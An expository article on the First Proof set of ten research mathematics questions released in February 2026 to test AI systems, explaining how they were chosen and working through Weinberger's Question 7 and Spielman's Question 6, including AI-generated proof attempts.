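# The ten First Proof questions of February 2026 and the research they came from

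## The ten questions, who posed them and how they were chosen

First Proof is a set of ten mathematics research questions that eleven mathematicians released in February 2026 to test AI systems. Each question came up in the research of one of these mathematicians, who had proved the answer but not published the proof. The questions come from very different areas of mathematics, and most are steps toward larger results. The mathematicians posted the questions with encrypted proofs, gave everyone about a week to try them, and then made the proofs readable.

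Eight of the eleven authors work at American universities: Mohammed Abouzaid at Stanford, Nikhil Srivastava at Berkeley, Lauren Williams at Harvard, Daniel Spielman at Yale, Andrew Blumberg at Columbia, Shmuel Weinberger at Chicago, and Rachel Ward and Joe Kileel at the University of Texas at Austin. Two work in Europe, Martin Hairer at EPFL in Lausanne and Imperial College London, and Paul Nelson at Aarhus. Tamara Kolda gives MathSci.ai as her affiliation. Ten of the eleven, the contributors, supplied one question each. Ward supplied none but later helped run a second batch. Press reports were unclear on this. Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*, credits all eleven with a problem.

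### How the set came about

The organisers met in early December 2025 at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley. At the time, most papers about AI systems doing mathematics came from the companies that make the systems, and Spielman told Howlett that the result "comes across as a bit of an advertisement". The other evidence had weaknesses too. Google's Gemini Deep Think had reached a gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but olympiad problems are exercises for gifted school pupils. Systems had also settled some open problems from the literature, but language models, which learn from huge bodies of text, sometimes find a forgotten proof and present it as their own. One proof from the start-up Axiom Math turned out to have come from this kind of literature search.

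The group tried roughly 20 candidate questions on Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, and ended with ten. A question qualified if it had arisen naturally in an author's research and that author already had a complete proof, of about five pages or less, that had not appeared on the internet or in print.

Each question had to have a finished proof because a system's failure on an open problem is hard to interpret. Nobody knows whether an open problem's statement is true, or whether it has a proof of manageable size. A finished proof removes both doubts. It also means the contributor can judge other attempts, since they know where the hard step lies and can check it first.

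The ban on published proofs guards against retrieval, since a model can repeat a proof it has read and an outsider cannot easily tell repetition from reasoning. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had no part in the project, told Howlett that this made First Proof a better experiment than any he had seen. The ban kept out full proofs but not every useful hint. Hairer had earlier posted a very short sketch of the proof for Question 1 on his homepage. After seeing a good AI answer to Question 10, Kolda searched the literature and found the answer's main idea in a 2016 preprint.

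The organisers tightened this step when they prepared a second batch of problems in the spring of 2026. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that they dropped two candidates after a preliminary trial on AI models. One problem reduced immediately to a known result, and for the other, a model's search found a reference that quickly led to the answer.

Trying questions on commercial systems carries a risk because the text passes through a company's servers. The eleven authors noted in a footnote to their paper that, as they read the terms of service, OpenAI may keep a chat for longer than 30 days once it has cut the link to the user, and Google may keep a chat for up to three years if human reviewers have looked at it. For the second batch, the organisers ran their preliminary trials under an arrangement with no data retention.

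The five-page limit on proofs shaped the set more than any other condition. It excludes proofs that are difficult because they are long, such as those that split into many cases or need fifty pages to set up a new theory. This rules out most of the theorems that establish a mathematician's reputation. A short proof can still be deep, because it may rely on long ones. Weinberger's solution to Question 7 takes about a page, but it uses a known case of the Novikov conjecture, a major problem in the topology of manifolds. A reader can therefore need years of background to follow a five-page proof. The organisers raised the limit to eight pages for the second batch.

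### Dates and versions

The paper is dated 5 February 2026 on arXiv, the public repository where mathematicians post preprints, and 6 February on its title page. On 4 and 5 February the authors ran a last test of the questions (the organisers' test) on two public systems, Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. On 5 February they also encrypted their own proofs, which hid the answers and fixed them, so that no contributor could improve a proof after seeing what others had found. The proofs (the released solutions) came out on 13 February. The paper's second version, dated 17 March, contains them unchanged, along with each contributor's comments on the best answers from the organisers' test.

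Yale's Cowles Foundation also issued the same material on 1 April as a 68-page discussion paper, *First Proof Solutions and Comments* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). Its abstract gives the questions' release date as 5 February 2025, a misprint for 2026.

During the week in between, anyone could take part, and the organisers set no rules for participants and graded nothing. Abouzaid told Scientific American that the team thought of the round as an experiment and wanted feedback. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the project had no funding at this stage, and AI systems together solved at least six of the ten questions.

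### The questions and their answers

Eight of the ten questions are yes-or-no questions, and the answer is yes to six of them and no to two. Since anyone can guess yes or no, an answer to one of these has little value without a proof. For Question 5 the solver has to produce a definition and a theorem about it, and for Question 10 an algorithm. The table puts each question in plain words, and therefore somewhat less precisely.

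| No. | Contributor | Co-authors of the released solution | Field | The question in plain words | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Martin Hairer | Jacopo Peroni | Stochastic analysis | Add a fixed smooth function to a random field from quantum theory. Do the old and the new field agree on which events have probability zero? | No |
| 2 | Paul Nelson | none | Representation theory | Can one test function for a group of matrices serve in a certain integral against every suitable representation of the next smaller group? | Yes |
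| 3 | Lauren Williams | Houcine Ben Dali | Algebraic combinatorics | Is there a natural random process whose long-run probabilities come from interpolation Macdonald polynomials? | Yes |
| 4 | Nikhil Srivastava | Jorge Garza Vargas, Zack Stier | Polynomials and free probability | Combine two polynomials with real roots by a standard operation. Is the reciprocal of the result's "Fisher information", a measure of how crowded the roots are, at least the sum of the two original reciprocals? | Yes |
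| 5 | Andrew Blumberg | Michael Hill, Tyler Lawson | Algebraic topology | How should one sort objects with symmetry by connectivity when only some of the usual constructions are allowed, and how can one recognise the level of a given object? | A definition, and a test that uses fixed points |
| 6 | Daniel Spielman | none | Spectral graph theory | Does every network contain a large set of points whose internal connections are weak compared with the whole network? | Yes |
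| 7 | Shmuel Weinberger | Sylvain Cappell, M. Yan | Lattices in Lie groups | Take a certain kind of symmetry group with an element of order two. Can it be the group of loops of a closed manifold whose unwrapped version has no holes that rational numbers can detect? | No |
| 8 | Mohammed Abouzaid | none | Symplectic geometry | Take a surface in four dimensions made of flat "Lagrangian" pieces, four at each corner. Can one smooth it and keep it Lagrangian throughout? | Yes |
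| 9 | Joe Kileel | D. Miao, G. Lerman | Tensor analysis | Are there polynomial equations that reveal whether unknown scale factors in the data from several cameras have a simple product form? | Yes |
| 10 | Tamara Kolda | Johannes Brust | Numerical linear algebra | How can one fit a model to a tensor with missing entries without writing out the huge matrix involved? | An iterative method |

The authors name nine fields for their ten questions, and those names fill nine of the ten entries in the field column. The exception is Question 4, which none of the nine names fits closely. It asks about the roots of polynomials, and its inequality is modeled on ones in information theory and in free probability, a theory of random quantities for which the order of multiplication matters.

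### Mostly lemmas, from the last stage of research

The authors say that most of the questions are lemmas from larger works. A lemma is a proved statement used mainly as a step towards a larger theorem. It needs as complete a proof as any theorem and differs only in its intended use. Mathematicians seldom publish a lemma on its own, which explains how ten experts could each have a finished, unpublished proof at the same time.

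The released solutions fit this description. Spielman proved his lemma while working with Yin Tat Lee and Richard Peng on a 2015 paper about fast methods for solving linear equations. They left it out because the main results did not need it, and it went unused for a decade. Nelson calls his result a "lemma" in quotation marks and promises a sharper form in joint work with Subhajit Jana. Abouzaid expanded his note from a short motivating discussion in a longer paper, adding details he would normally omit. Blumberg's solution is an excerpt from a paper with Hill and Lawson.

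Other questions fit the label "lemma" less well. The inequality of Question 4 was a conjecture of the mathematician D. Shlyakhtenko before Srivastava and his co-authors proved it, and it could be the main theorem of a paper. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) adds that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the authors solved them. OpenAI was presenting its own attempts and had an interest in the problems looking hard, but the remark is compatible with the authors' account, because calling a result a lemma does not indicate how hard it is to prove.

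The authors also caution that a correct answer demonstrates ability at only one stage of research. Before there is a statement to prove, somebody has to notice that a question is worth asking, find definitions under which it makes sense, and decide which version might be true. First Proof tests only the last and best-specified stage, proving a statement that has already been written down. Abouzaid and colleagues return to this point in the second batch, where they call the discovery of good conjectures and concepts at least as important as proof but admit that they have no concrete proposal for testing it.

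Question 8 shows how much work can precede the statement of a problem. The condition that exactly four flat pieces meet at every corner makes the standard local picture available, and Abouzaid had included it before anyone else saw the question, so a solver doesn't have to search for the right hypothesis. Some of the other questions leave more of the formulation to the solver. Question 3 specifies the long-run probabilities and leaves the solver to invent the random process. Question 9 asks for equations without hinting at their form. Question 5 makes the definition part of the task, though an earlier paper by Hill and Carolyn Yarnall on a special case is a close model for the theorem that goes with it.

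### Concepts that several questions share

A group is a collection of operations that can be carried out in sequence and undone. More exactly, it is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. The rule must be associative, meaning that (ab)c = a(bc). The set must contain an identity element, which changes nothing, and an inverse for every element, which cancels it. The eight symmetries of a square form a group, with four rotations (including the one through zero degrees) and four reflections. The rotations alone form a smaller group, called a subgroup. Repeating a reflection returns the square to where it started, so a reflection has order two. An element other than the identity is called torsion if repeating it finitely many times gives the identity. The presence of torsion is decisive for Question 7. The integers under addition have no torsion because, for example, adding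 3 repeatedly never gives 0. The groups in Question 2 consist of invertible matrices under multiplication, and Question 5 concerns objects on which a finite group acts.

A manifold is a space that looks like Euclidean space of a fixed dimension near each of its points. The surface of the Earth is a two-dimensional manifold because a small patch around any point looks like a piece of the plane. A figure of eight is not a manifold, because no neighbourhood of the crossing point looks like a piece of a line. A closed manifold is compact and has no boundary. For a space inside Euclidean space, compact means that it has finite extent and contains all its limit points. A sphere is closed, but the infinite plane is not, because it isn't compact, and neither is a disc that includes its rim, because it has a boundary. Question 7 asks which groups can belong to closed manifolds of a special type. The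 surface in Question 8 is also a manifold, but it has creases and corners, so it resembles the plane near those points only if bending is allowed.

Questions 4 and 6 depend on a way to compare matrices. A matrix is symmetric if it equals its mirror image across the main diagonal. A number λ is an eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix A if Av = λv for some nonzero vector v, which means that A only scales v. The matrix is positive semidefinite if none of its eigenvalues is negative, or equivalently if xᵀAx is at least zero for every vector x, where xᵀ is x written as a row. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has eigenvalues 3 and 1, so it is positive semidefinite. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) is not, even though all its entries are positive, because its eigenvalues are 3 and −1.

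"A is at most B" then means that B − A is positive semidefinite, so xᵀAx never exceeds xᵀBx for any x. This order behaves much like the order of numbers, except that two matrices may be incomparable. For example, suppose A has 1 and 0 on the diagonal, B has 0 and 1, and both have zeros elsewhere. Then xᵀAx is larger for x = (1, 0) and xᵀBx is larger for x = (0, 1), so neither matrix is at most the other. An inequality between matrices is a strong statement because it requires an inequality between numbers to hold for every x. Question 6 asks for an inequality of this kind.

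A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A list of numbers has one index, and a matrix has two, a row and a column. A record of temperatures at 3 places, on 4 days and at 5 altitudes has three indices and 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 entries. Question 10 starts from a tensor with only some entries known. In Question 9, the data from n cameras fill a tensor with four indices, each running from 1 to 3n.

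The theory of matrices is far more complete than that of tensors, so a common first step is to rearrange a tensor into a matrix, called a flattening or unfolding. One index labels the rows, and all the others together label the columns. The table of temperatures has three flattenings, of sizes 3 × 20, 4 × 15 and 5 × 12. A flattening of the tensor in Question 9 has 3n rows and (3n)³ = 27n³ columns.

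Flattening a tensor can reveal a simple pattern in its entries. Suppose each entry is a product of one factor per index, tᵢⱼₖ = aᵢbⱼcₖ. In the first flattening, row i is aᵢ times the row of all products bⱼcₖ. Every row is a multiple of the same row, so the matrix has rank one (the rank is the number of linearly independent rows). For a 3 × 4 × 5 tensor, 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 numbers then determine all 60 entries. Real data rarely have rank one, but a low rank still means that a few numbers determine many, and Questions 9 and 10 both use this.

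The questions are listed here by the date of the earlier work each one extends. Question 7 comes first because it completes a theorem from a doctoral thesis on lattices, which are discrete groups inside continuous ones. Questions that build on papers from 2024 and 2025 come later. Question 8 is last because the paper it builds on has not yet appeared. In that paper, Abouzaid develops a theory of polyhedral surfaces so that computers can explore conjectures in symplectic geometry.

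## Question 7, Shmuel Weinberger: symmetry groups with torsion and closed manifolds

Question 7 in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) concerns a uniform lattice Γ in a real semisimple group, where Γ has some 2-torsion, meaning an element of order two. The question is whether a closed manifold can have fundamental group Γ and a universal cover that is acyclic over the rational numbers. Sylvain Cappell, Weinberger and M. Yan proved that it cannot, completing a theorem that Weinberger's student Jim Fowler had proved for torsion of odd order.

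### Loops, covers and lattices

The fundamental group of a space consists of the loops that start and end at a chosen point, where two loops count as the same element if one can be continuously deformed into the other. The product of two loops is the loop that follows the first and then the second. On a circle, a loop is determined by how many times it goes around and in which direction, so the fundamental group is the integers. On a sphere, every loop shrinks to a point, so the group is trivial.

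Unwrapping every loop of a space gives its universal cover. The universal cover of a circle is an infinite line, and that of a torus is a plane. The fundamental group acts on the universal cover by moving it onto itself, and gluing together all points that differ by such a move gives back the original space. This action is free, meaning that only the identity leaves any point fixed.

Homology groups measure the holes of a space in each dimension. With rational coefficients, a hole does not count if some multiple of it can be filled. For example, if a solid ball is attached to an ordinary sphere so that the ball's boundary wraps twice around the sphere, the ball fills twice the sphere but not the sphere itself. This leaves a hole of order two over the integers and none over the rationals. A space is acyclic over the rationals (rationally acyclic) if it has the same rational homology as a point.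 Avramidi (2015) notes that the universal cover of a manifold is rationally acyclic exactly when all the manifold's higher homotopy groups are torsion.

A Lie group is a group that is also a smooth manifold, such as the invertible matrices of a given size. It is semisimple if its only connected abelian normal subgroup is the trivial one, as is the case for the symmetry group of hyperbolic space. A lattice in a Lie group is a discrete subgroup whose quotient has finite volume, and the lattice is uniform if the quotient is compact. For example, the points with integer coordinates form a lattice in the plane, although the plane is not semisimple.

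### Why torsion makes the question hard

Let G be a semisimple Lie group and K a maximal compact subgroup. The quotient G/K is a contractible manifold (one that shrinks continuously to a point), and a lattice Γ in G acts on it. If G is the group of 2 × 2 real matrices of determinant one, for example, K is the group of rotations and G/K is the hyperbolic plane. The elements of Γ that fix a given point of G/K form a discrete subgroup of a compact group, so this subgroup is finite. If Γ has no torsion, its only finite subgroup is the trivial one, so Γ acts freely. If Γ is also uniform, the quotient of G/K by Γ is a closed manifold, called a locally symmetric space, with fundamental group Γ and contractible universal cover.

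An element of finite order, however, always fixes a point of G/K, by a theorem of Élie Cartan. The quotient then has special points, and Γ is no longer its fundamental group. Replacing G/K by another contractible manifold does not help. If an element of order n acted freely on one, the quotient by its powers would be a finite-dimensional space with the same homology as the cyclic group of order n, but that group has nonzero homology in infinitely many dimensions. The 2018 paper *On the stable Cannon Conjecture* lists an algebraic version among its basic facts: a group is torsion-free if it satisfies Poincaré duality over the integers, the symmetry between homology in complementary dimensions that closed manifolds have.

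This argument fails over the rationals, because a finite group has no rational homology above dimension zero. Fowler (2012) points out in *Finiteness properties for some rational Poincaré duality groups* that uniform lattices satisfy rational Poincaré duality even when they have torsion. For every n, he also constructs a closed manifold whose universal cover is rationally acyclic and whose fundamental group has an element of order n. Torsion alone therefore does not rule out such a manifold, so a proof for Question 7 has to use the fact that Γ is a lattice.

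### The case of dimension two

The hyperbolic plane contains a triangle with angles π/2, π/3 and π/7, which add up to 41/42 of π. Copies of this triangle, reflected across their sides, tile the plane. The rotations of order 2, 3 and 7 about its corners generate a triangle group, which has torsion and is infinite because the tiling has infinitely many triangles. The group is a uniform lattice because the quotient of the plane by the group consists of just two triangles, glued along their edges into a sphere with three pointed corners.

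A closed manifold of the kind in Question 7 whose fundamental group is this triangle group would have to be a surface. The triangle group has a torsion-free subgroup of finite index, which corresponds to a finite cover of the manifold. That cover has the same rational homology as a closed hyperbolic surface, so its dimension must be two. But the triangle group is infinite and has torsion, and no closed surface has such a fundamental group. The sphere's fundamental group is trivial, the projective plane's has order two, and every other closed surface has the plane as its universal cover, so its fundamental group has no torsion.

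Fowler's paper gives a test that excludes triangle groups without using the list of surfaces. Suppose a finite complex, a space built from finitely many cells, has fundamental group Γ and a rationally acyclic universal cover. Let π be a torsion-free normal subgroup of finite index, and let g be a nontrivial element of the finite quotient Γ/π. Then g acts on two compact spaces, the cover of the complex corresponding to π and the locally symmetric space of π. It acts the same way on the rational homology of both, so its Lefschetz number, an alternating sum of traces of that action, is also the same. This number is zero because g acts freely on the cover. It also equals the Euler characteristic of the set of points that g fixes in the locally symmetric space, so that Euler characteristic must be zero. But a rotation of order two fixes isolated points, and their Euler characteristic is the number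 of points, which is not zero. The triangle group therefore fails the test, and not even a finite complex with these properties exists.

Fowler's main theorem says that a suitable finite complex exists whenever, for every nontrivial subgroup of the finite group, each component of the fixed set has Euler characteristic zero. Reflections can satisfy this condition. For example, when a surface with two holes lies flat and is reflected in the horizontal plane that cuts it in half, the fixed points form three circles, each with Euler characteristic zero. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026) applies the theorem to reflections of closed hyperbolic manifolds of any even dimension, where the fixed set is a closed manifold of odd dimension and therefore has Euler characteristic zero. For these lattices, a finite complex with all the required homology exists, and the proof has to show why no closed manifold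 does. In dimension two, the classification of surfaces is enough to show this, but higher dimensions have no such classification.

### From Borel to the last open case

Question 7 comes from a long-running study of how far a manifold's fundamental group determines the manifold. Armand Borel conjectured in a letter to Jean-Pierre Serre that a closed manifold with contractible universal cover is determined up to homeomorphism by its fundamental group. This conjecture is the starting point of Weinberger's *Variations on a Theme of Borel*, which circulated as a draft in 2019 before Cambridge University Press published it. (The released solution gives the title as "Variations on a theorem of Borel".) Borel's conjecture is about uniqueness, but there is also the existence problem of which groups occur as fundamental groups of such manifolds. Fowler asked a rational version of this in his paper,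 namely whether every finitely presented group with rational Poincaré duality is the fundamental group of a closed rational homology manifold (a slight generalisation of a manifold) with rationally acyclic universal cover.

Fowler (2009) wrote his thesis at Chicago under Weinberger. According to the released solution, he proved there that if a uniform lattice in a real semisimple group has odd torsion, no closed manifold has that fundamental group and a rationally acyclic universal cover. His 2012 article, which grew out of the thesis, deals mainly with finite complexes, and the released solution cites Weinberger's book for a proof of the theorem on odd torsion. The book listed the case of 2-torsion as an open problem.

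Cappell, Weinberger and Yan had worked on a related problem, whether a finite group acting on a manifold with contractible universal cover must fix a point. In *Existential problems*, a chapter of the book, Weinberger reports that they found actions without fixed points for every finite group whose order is not a power of a prime. For Question 7 they combined the Novikov conjecture with work from Borel's 1960 seminar on transformation groups and an argument from Weinberger's 1987 paper on group actions and higher signatures. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no separate paper on the result and no correction to it.

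### The released proof

The proof first reduces the problem to a smaller group. Γ has a torsion-free normal subgroup π of finite index, and π together with one involution (an element of order two, which undoes itself when repeated) generates a subgroup of finite index in Γ. A closed manifold with fundamental group Γ has a finite cover whose fundamental group is this subgroup, and the cover is also closed and has the same universal cover. So one may assume that π and a single involution generate Γ.

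Suppose X is a closed manifold with fundamental group Γ and rationally acyclic universal cover. Let Y be its double cover with fundamental group π, and let M be the locally symmetric space of π. The involution acts on Y by swapping the two sheets over X, so it has no fixed points there. It acts on M as an isometry with a nonempty fixed set F. There is a map f from Y to M that commutes with the involution. Y and M have the same dimension m, and one can take both to be oriented.

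The map f has a degree d, the number of times Y covers M, counted with signs. The degree is nonzero because f matches the rational homology of the two manifolds, but it could still be 2 or 5. The proof uses the symmetric signature to determine d. The ordinary signature of a manifold is the number of positive eigenvalues of its intersection pairing minus the number of negative ones. The symmetric signature refines this by including the fundamental group π. It is the chain complex of the universal cover together with its Poincaré duality, taken as an element of an algebraically defined group L(ℝπ). Over the real numbers, f is an equivalence of chain complexes that multiplies the duality by d. Rescaling over the real numbers removes the size of d, just as rescaling x by √5 turns 5x² into x². Y and M therefore have the same symmetric signature up to sign.

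The Novikov conjecture now determines the degree d. Sergei Novikov conjectured that the higher signatures of a manifold, which combine its curvature classes with its fundamental group, do not change under homotopy equivalence. A stronger algebraic form says that the assembly map, from a homology group of π to L(ℝπ), loses no rational information. Gennadi Kasparov proved a strong form of the conjecture in 1988 for discrete subgroups of connected Lie groups. The symmetric signature therefore determines a homology class, whose top-dimensional part is the image of the manifold's fundamental class in the homology of π. Since the signatures of Y and M agree up to sign, so do these images, and d is 1 or −1.

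The contradiction appears in the homology of Γ with coefficients modulo 2. Y covers X twice, so its class there is twice that of X, which is zero. For M, Weinberger's argument from 1987 starts with the product of M with an interval. At the top end, one glues each point to its image under the involution, except in a small neighbourhood of F. The glued part is no longer boundary, so the boundary at the top is now the neighbourhood of F with opposite points of its rim glued together. A disc with opposite rim points glued is a projective plane, and in general the result is a bundle of projective spaces over F. This bundle and M together bound a manifold one dimension higher, so they have the same class modulo 2.

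The class of the bundle is not zero. F is a closed manifold with contractible universal cover, so it represents a nonzero class in the homology of its fundamental group, and a result from Borel's seminar shows that this class remains nonzero in the homology of Γ. M and Y therefore have different classes, but the Novikov conjecture implies that they are equal up to sign. An even degree would give no contradiction, because an even multiple of the class of M also vanishes modulo 2.

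A circle gives a simple example of this last step, though its group is not a lattice in a semisimple group. If we reflect the circle in a diameter and unwrap it to a line, Γ is generated by two reflections a and b of the line, at neighbouring fixed points, and one turn of the circle is the product ab. The first homology of Γ modulo 2 is obtained by letting all elements commute and setting every square to zero, so the class of one turn is a + b, which is not zero. The gluing construction turns the circle into two smaller circles, one for each fixed point, with classes a and b. If the involution is instead a half-turn, it fixes no point, and one full turn is the square of another element, so its class is zero.

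### Why simpler arguments fail

The AI systems in the organisers' test produced proofs that had the right answer but contained a false lemma. Weinberger found the same false lemma in an attempt with web search and in one without. It extends to noncompact spaces Lefschetz's theorem that a map without fixed points has Lefschetz number zero. His counterexample is a translation of the line, which has no fixed points. The line has compactly supported cohomology only in dimension one, where the translation acts as the identity, so the Lefschetz number computed from this cohomology is −1 rather than zero.

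According to Weinberger, these attempts used only two properties of the supposed manifold, that it is a finite complex and that it satisfies Poincaré duality. A better lemma would not have fixed them, because there are spaces with both properties, at least rationally, whose fundamental group is a lattice with torsion. To construct one, we can take any uniform lattice Γ with torsion in a linear semisimple group and multiply the associated space by a closed hyperbolic 3-manifold. Every fixed set is then a product with a closed 3-manifold, so its Euler characteristic is zero and Fowler's condition holds. The new fundamental group is again a lattice, in a larger semisimple group. The released proof avoids this problem because it also uses the local structure of a manifold, which ties the symmetric signature to the homology of π.

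Other attempts relied on the rule that a double cover has twice the Euler characteristic of its base. This rule holds for finite complexes but not in general. The infinite-dimensional sphere is a double cover of infinite-dimensional projective space, but both have the rational homology of a point and thus Euler characteristic 1. Weinberger gives a three-dimensional example with infinitely many cells.

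### Aletheia's two proofs

OpenAI also tried the question, and the title of its attempt in *First Proof?* (2026) states the wrong answer. Google DeepMind ran its research agent Aletheia on two base models and got a proof from each, called 7A and 7B. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) classify 7A as critically flawed and 7B as correct, the latter based on the unanimous judgement of three experts.

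The error in 7A is the rule about double covers. An element of order two acts freely on the universal cover, whose compactly supported cohomology is one-dimensional by Poincaré duality. 7A is right that the element therefore has Lefschetz number 1 or −1, but applying the rule to this infinite cover gives zero, which looks like a contradiction. The argument never uses the assumption that Γ is a lattice, so it would also rule out the closed manifolds with 2-torsion that Fowler constructed in 2012.

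Like the human proof, 7B compares the supposed manifold with the locally symmetric space and uses Kasparov's theorem to show that the map between them has degree 1 or −1. Where the human proof uses a cobordism, 7B proves directly that the degree is even. If the degree were odd, the map would embed the mod 2 equivariant cohomology of the locally symmetric space in that of the other manifold. By a localisation theorem, this cohomology depends only on the fixed points once one element is inverted. The involution has fixed points on the locally symmetric space and none on the other manifold, so something nonzero would have to embed in zero. This is arguably easier to follow than the human proof, since it needs neither the projective bundle nor its class in the homology of Γ.

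Feng and colleagues did not recognise 7B as correct at first. It arrived late, they had few people who could check it, and before the deadline they guessed that it was wrong. Question 7 also took about ten times more computation than they had ever seen the agent use.

Both the released proof and 7B depend on the unstated assumption that the ambient Lie group is linear, meaning that it is a group of matrices. They get the torsion-free subgroup π from Selberg's lemma, which applies to finitely generated linear groups. Some semisimple Lie groups are not linear, and the lemma does not supply π for lattices in those groups. Specialists usually take the ambient group to be linear, and Weinberger writes "linear semisimple group" in his comments, although the question has only "real semi-simple group". Without this convention, the question includes cases that neither proof settles.

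The missing word affected a later experiment in automatic proof checking. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) had an AI agent expand each step of a proof and account for every theorem used. The agent rejected 7A, which three simpler checking procedures had accepted, but it also failed to verify 7B in all three runs because it would not assume linearity. When Sun supplied that assumption and a sketch of the reference solution, the agent accepted 7B. Sun also ran the agent ten times on the first argument of 7A, with linearity stated. It rejected the argument nine times, but partly because the false step contradicted earlier statements, which is not a fault in a proof by contradiction.

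## Question 6, Daniel Spielman: large vertex sets with weak internal connections in a graph

Question 6 is whether every graph contains a large set of vertices whose connections to one another are weak compared with the graph as a whole. In 2015, while working on fast ways to solve linear equations, Spielman proved that every graph does. His proof relies mainly on eigenvalues and averages, so it takes much less background to follow than the proof for Question 7.

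### Graphs, Laplacians and light sets

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that join some pairs of them. Each edge has a positive weight, which is 1 unless otherwise specified. The Laplacian L of a graph with n vertices is an n × n matrix. Its diagonal entry for a vertex is the total weight of the edges at that vertex, and its entry for two different vertices s and t is −w(s,t), where w(s,t) is the weight of the edge between them, or 0 if there is no edge.

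This matrix is useful because of the formula

xᵀLx = sum over all edges of w(s,t)(xₛ − xₜ)²,

where x assigns a number to each vertex. In a survey, Spielman describes the sum as a measure of how smooth x is over the edges, since it grows when x jumps across an edge. If the edges are wires with conductance w and x gives the voltages, the sum is the power that the network uses.

Let S be a set of vertices, and let L_S be the Laplacian of the graph that keeps all the vertices but only the edges with both ends in S. The set S is ε-light if L_S is at most εL. This means that whatever numbers we assign to the vertices, the edges inside S contribute at most a fraction ε of the whole sum. Question 6 asks for a single constant c > 0 such that every graph, for every ε between 0 and 1, has an ε-light set of at least cεn vertices.

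A set of vertices is independent if no edge joins two of them. A set is 0-light exactly when it is independent, so lightness is a graded form of independence. Spielman writes that he might have called it "spectral independence" if that term had not already been in use.

A set S can fail to be ε-light even if each of its vertices has few of its edges inside S. Suppose two complete graphs of 100 vertices each (graphs in which every two vertices are joined) are connected by a single edge, and S consists of that edge's two ends. Each end has only one of its 100 edges inside S. But if x is 0 on one complete graph and 1 on the other, x changes only across the connecting edge. That edge contributes the whole sum, so S is not ε-light for any ε below 1.

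### How large c could be

In the complete graph on n vertices, a set S of k ≥ 2 vertices is ε-light exactly when k is at most εn. Adding a constant to every entry of x changes no difference xₛ − xₜ, so we can assume that the entries of x sum to zero. Then xᵀLx is n times the sum of their squares, and xᵀL_Sx is at most k times that sum, with equality when x is zero outside S. The largest possible ratio of xᵀL_Sx to xᵀLx is therefore k/n. So no general theorem can guarantee a set whose size grows faster than linearly in ε. An independent set in this graph has only one vertex, so even a small ε allows much larger sets when n is large.

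A graph made of disjoint edges shows that c is at most 1/2. If S contains both ends of an edge, setting x to 1 at one end and 0 everywhere else makes that edge contribute the whole sum. An ε-light set with ε below 1 can therefore contain at most one end of each edge, so it has at most n/2 vertices. Letting ε approach 1 gives the bound on c.

The same limit appears for small ε. If a graph consists of disjoint complete graphs with m vertices each, and ε is slightly below 2/m, a light set can contain at most one vertex from each complete graph. It therefore has at most n/m vertices, or about εn/2. The disjoint edges are the case m = 2.

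### Solving equations by removing vertices

Many calculations, such as finding the voltages in a large electrical network, require solving a system of equations Lx = b in which L is a Laplacian. The usual method is elimination, which uses one equation to remove one unknown and then repeats. For symmetric matrices this is called Cholesky factorisation. Removing an unknown removes a vertex from the graph, but it also joins all the neighbours of that vertex to one another. Removing a vertex with 1,000 neighbours can create almost 500,000 edges, so a graph that starts with few edges may quickly gain many.

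Yin Tat Lee, Richard Peng and Spielman addressed this problem in *Sparsified Cholesky Solvers for SDD Linear Systems* (2015). SDD stands for symmetric and diagonally dominant, a class of matrices slightly broader than the Laplacians. Their method removes many vertices at once, replaces the resulting dense graph with a sparse approximation, and repeats.

Removing a set S at once requires solving equations with the block of L that belongs to S. If S is independent, this block is diagonal and each equation takes a single division. If S is ε-light, the block is close to diagonal. For any x that is zero outside S, we have xᵀLx = xᵀL_Sx + xᵀDx, where D is the diagonal matrix whose entries are the total edge weight from each vertex of S to vertices outside S. Lightness bounds xᵀL_Sx by εxᵀLx, so xᵀLx lies between xᵀDx and xᵀDx/(1 − ε). With ε = 1/10, D approximates the block to within about 11 percent,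 and a few rounds of correction remove the remaining error. For a fixed ε, the lemma also provides a set containing a fixed fraction of the vertices, so the number of rounds of removal grows only logarithmically in n.

Spielman says that the lemma could have given interesting variants of some results in the paper. The main results need only the weaker condition that each vertex of S has most of its edge weight on edges leaving S. The two ends of the connecting edge in the earlier example satisfy this condition.

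### Leverage scores and the barrier

Abouzaid and colleagues print the full proof, which shows that c = 1/42 works, for weighted graphs too. The proof first multiplies every Laplacian on both sides by L^(−1/2), the inverse square root of L on the vectors orthogonal to its null space. This turns L into the identity on those vectors, so S is ε-light exactly when every eigenvalue of N = L^(−1/2) L_S L^(−1/2) is at most ε.

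After this rescaling, the size of a single edge is its leverage score, which is its weight times the effective electrical resistance between its ends. The score is 1 if the edge is the only connection between two parts of the graph, and 2/n for every edge of a complete graph. In a connected graph the scores add up to n − 1.

An edge with a score above ε cannot lie inside an ε-light set. These edges are fairly easy to avoid. There are fewer than n/ε of them, so Turán's theorem on independent sets gives at least εn/3 vertices with no such edge between them. The hard part is to stop many edges with small scores from adding up in the same direction.

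Spielman builds S one vertex at a time. Many eigenvalues of N may be just below the largest, and the next vertex could push any of them up, so he controls them all with a barrier function. He chooses a number u above all the eigenvalues λᵢ and adds up the terms 1/(u − λᵢ). A term becomes huge when its eigenvalue gets close to u, so a bound on the sum keeps all the eigenvalues away from u. At each step he raises u by a small amount δ, which lowers the sum, and looks for a new vertex whose edges raise the sum by no more than that decrease. Joshua Batson, Spielman and Nikhil Srivastava, who contributed Question 4, introduced this method in *Twice-Ramanujan Sparsifiers* (2012) to approximate any graph by one with few edges.

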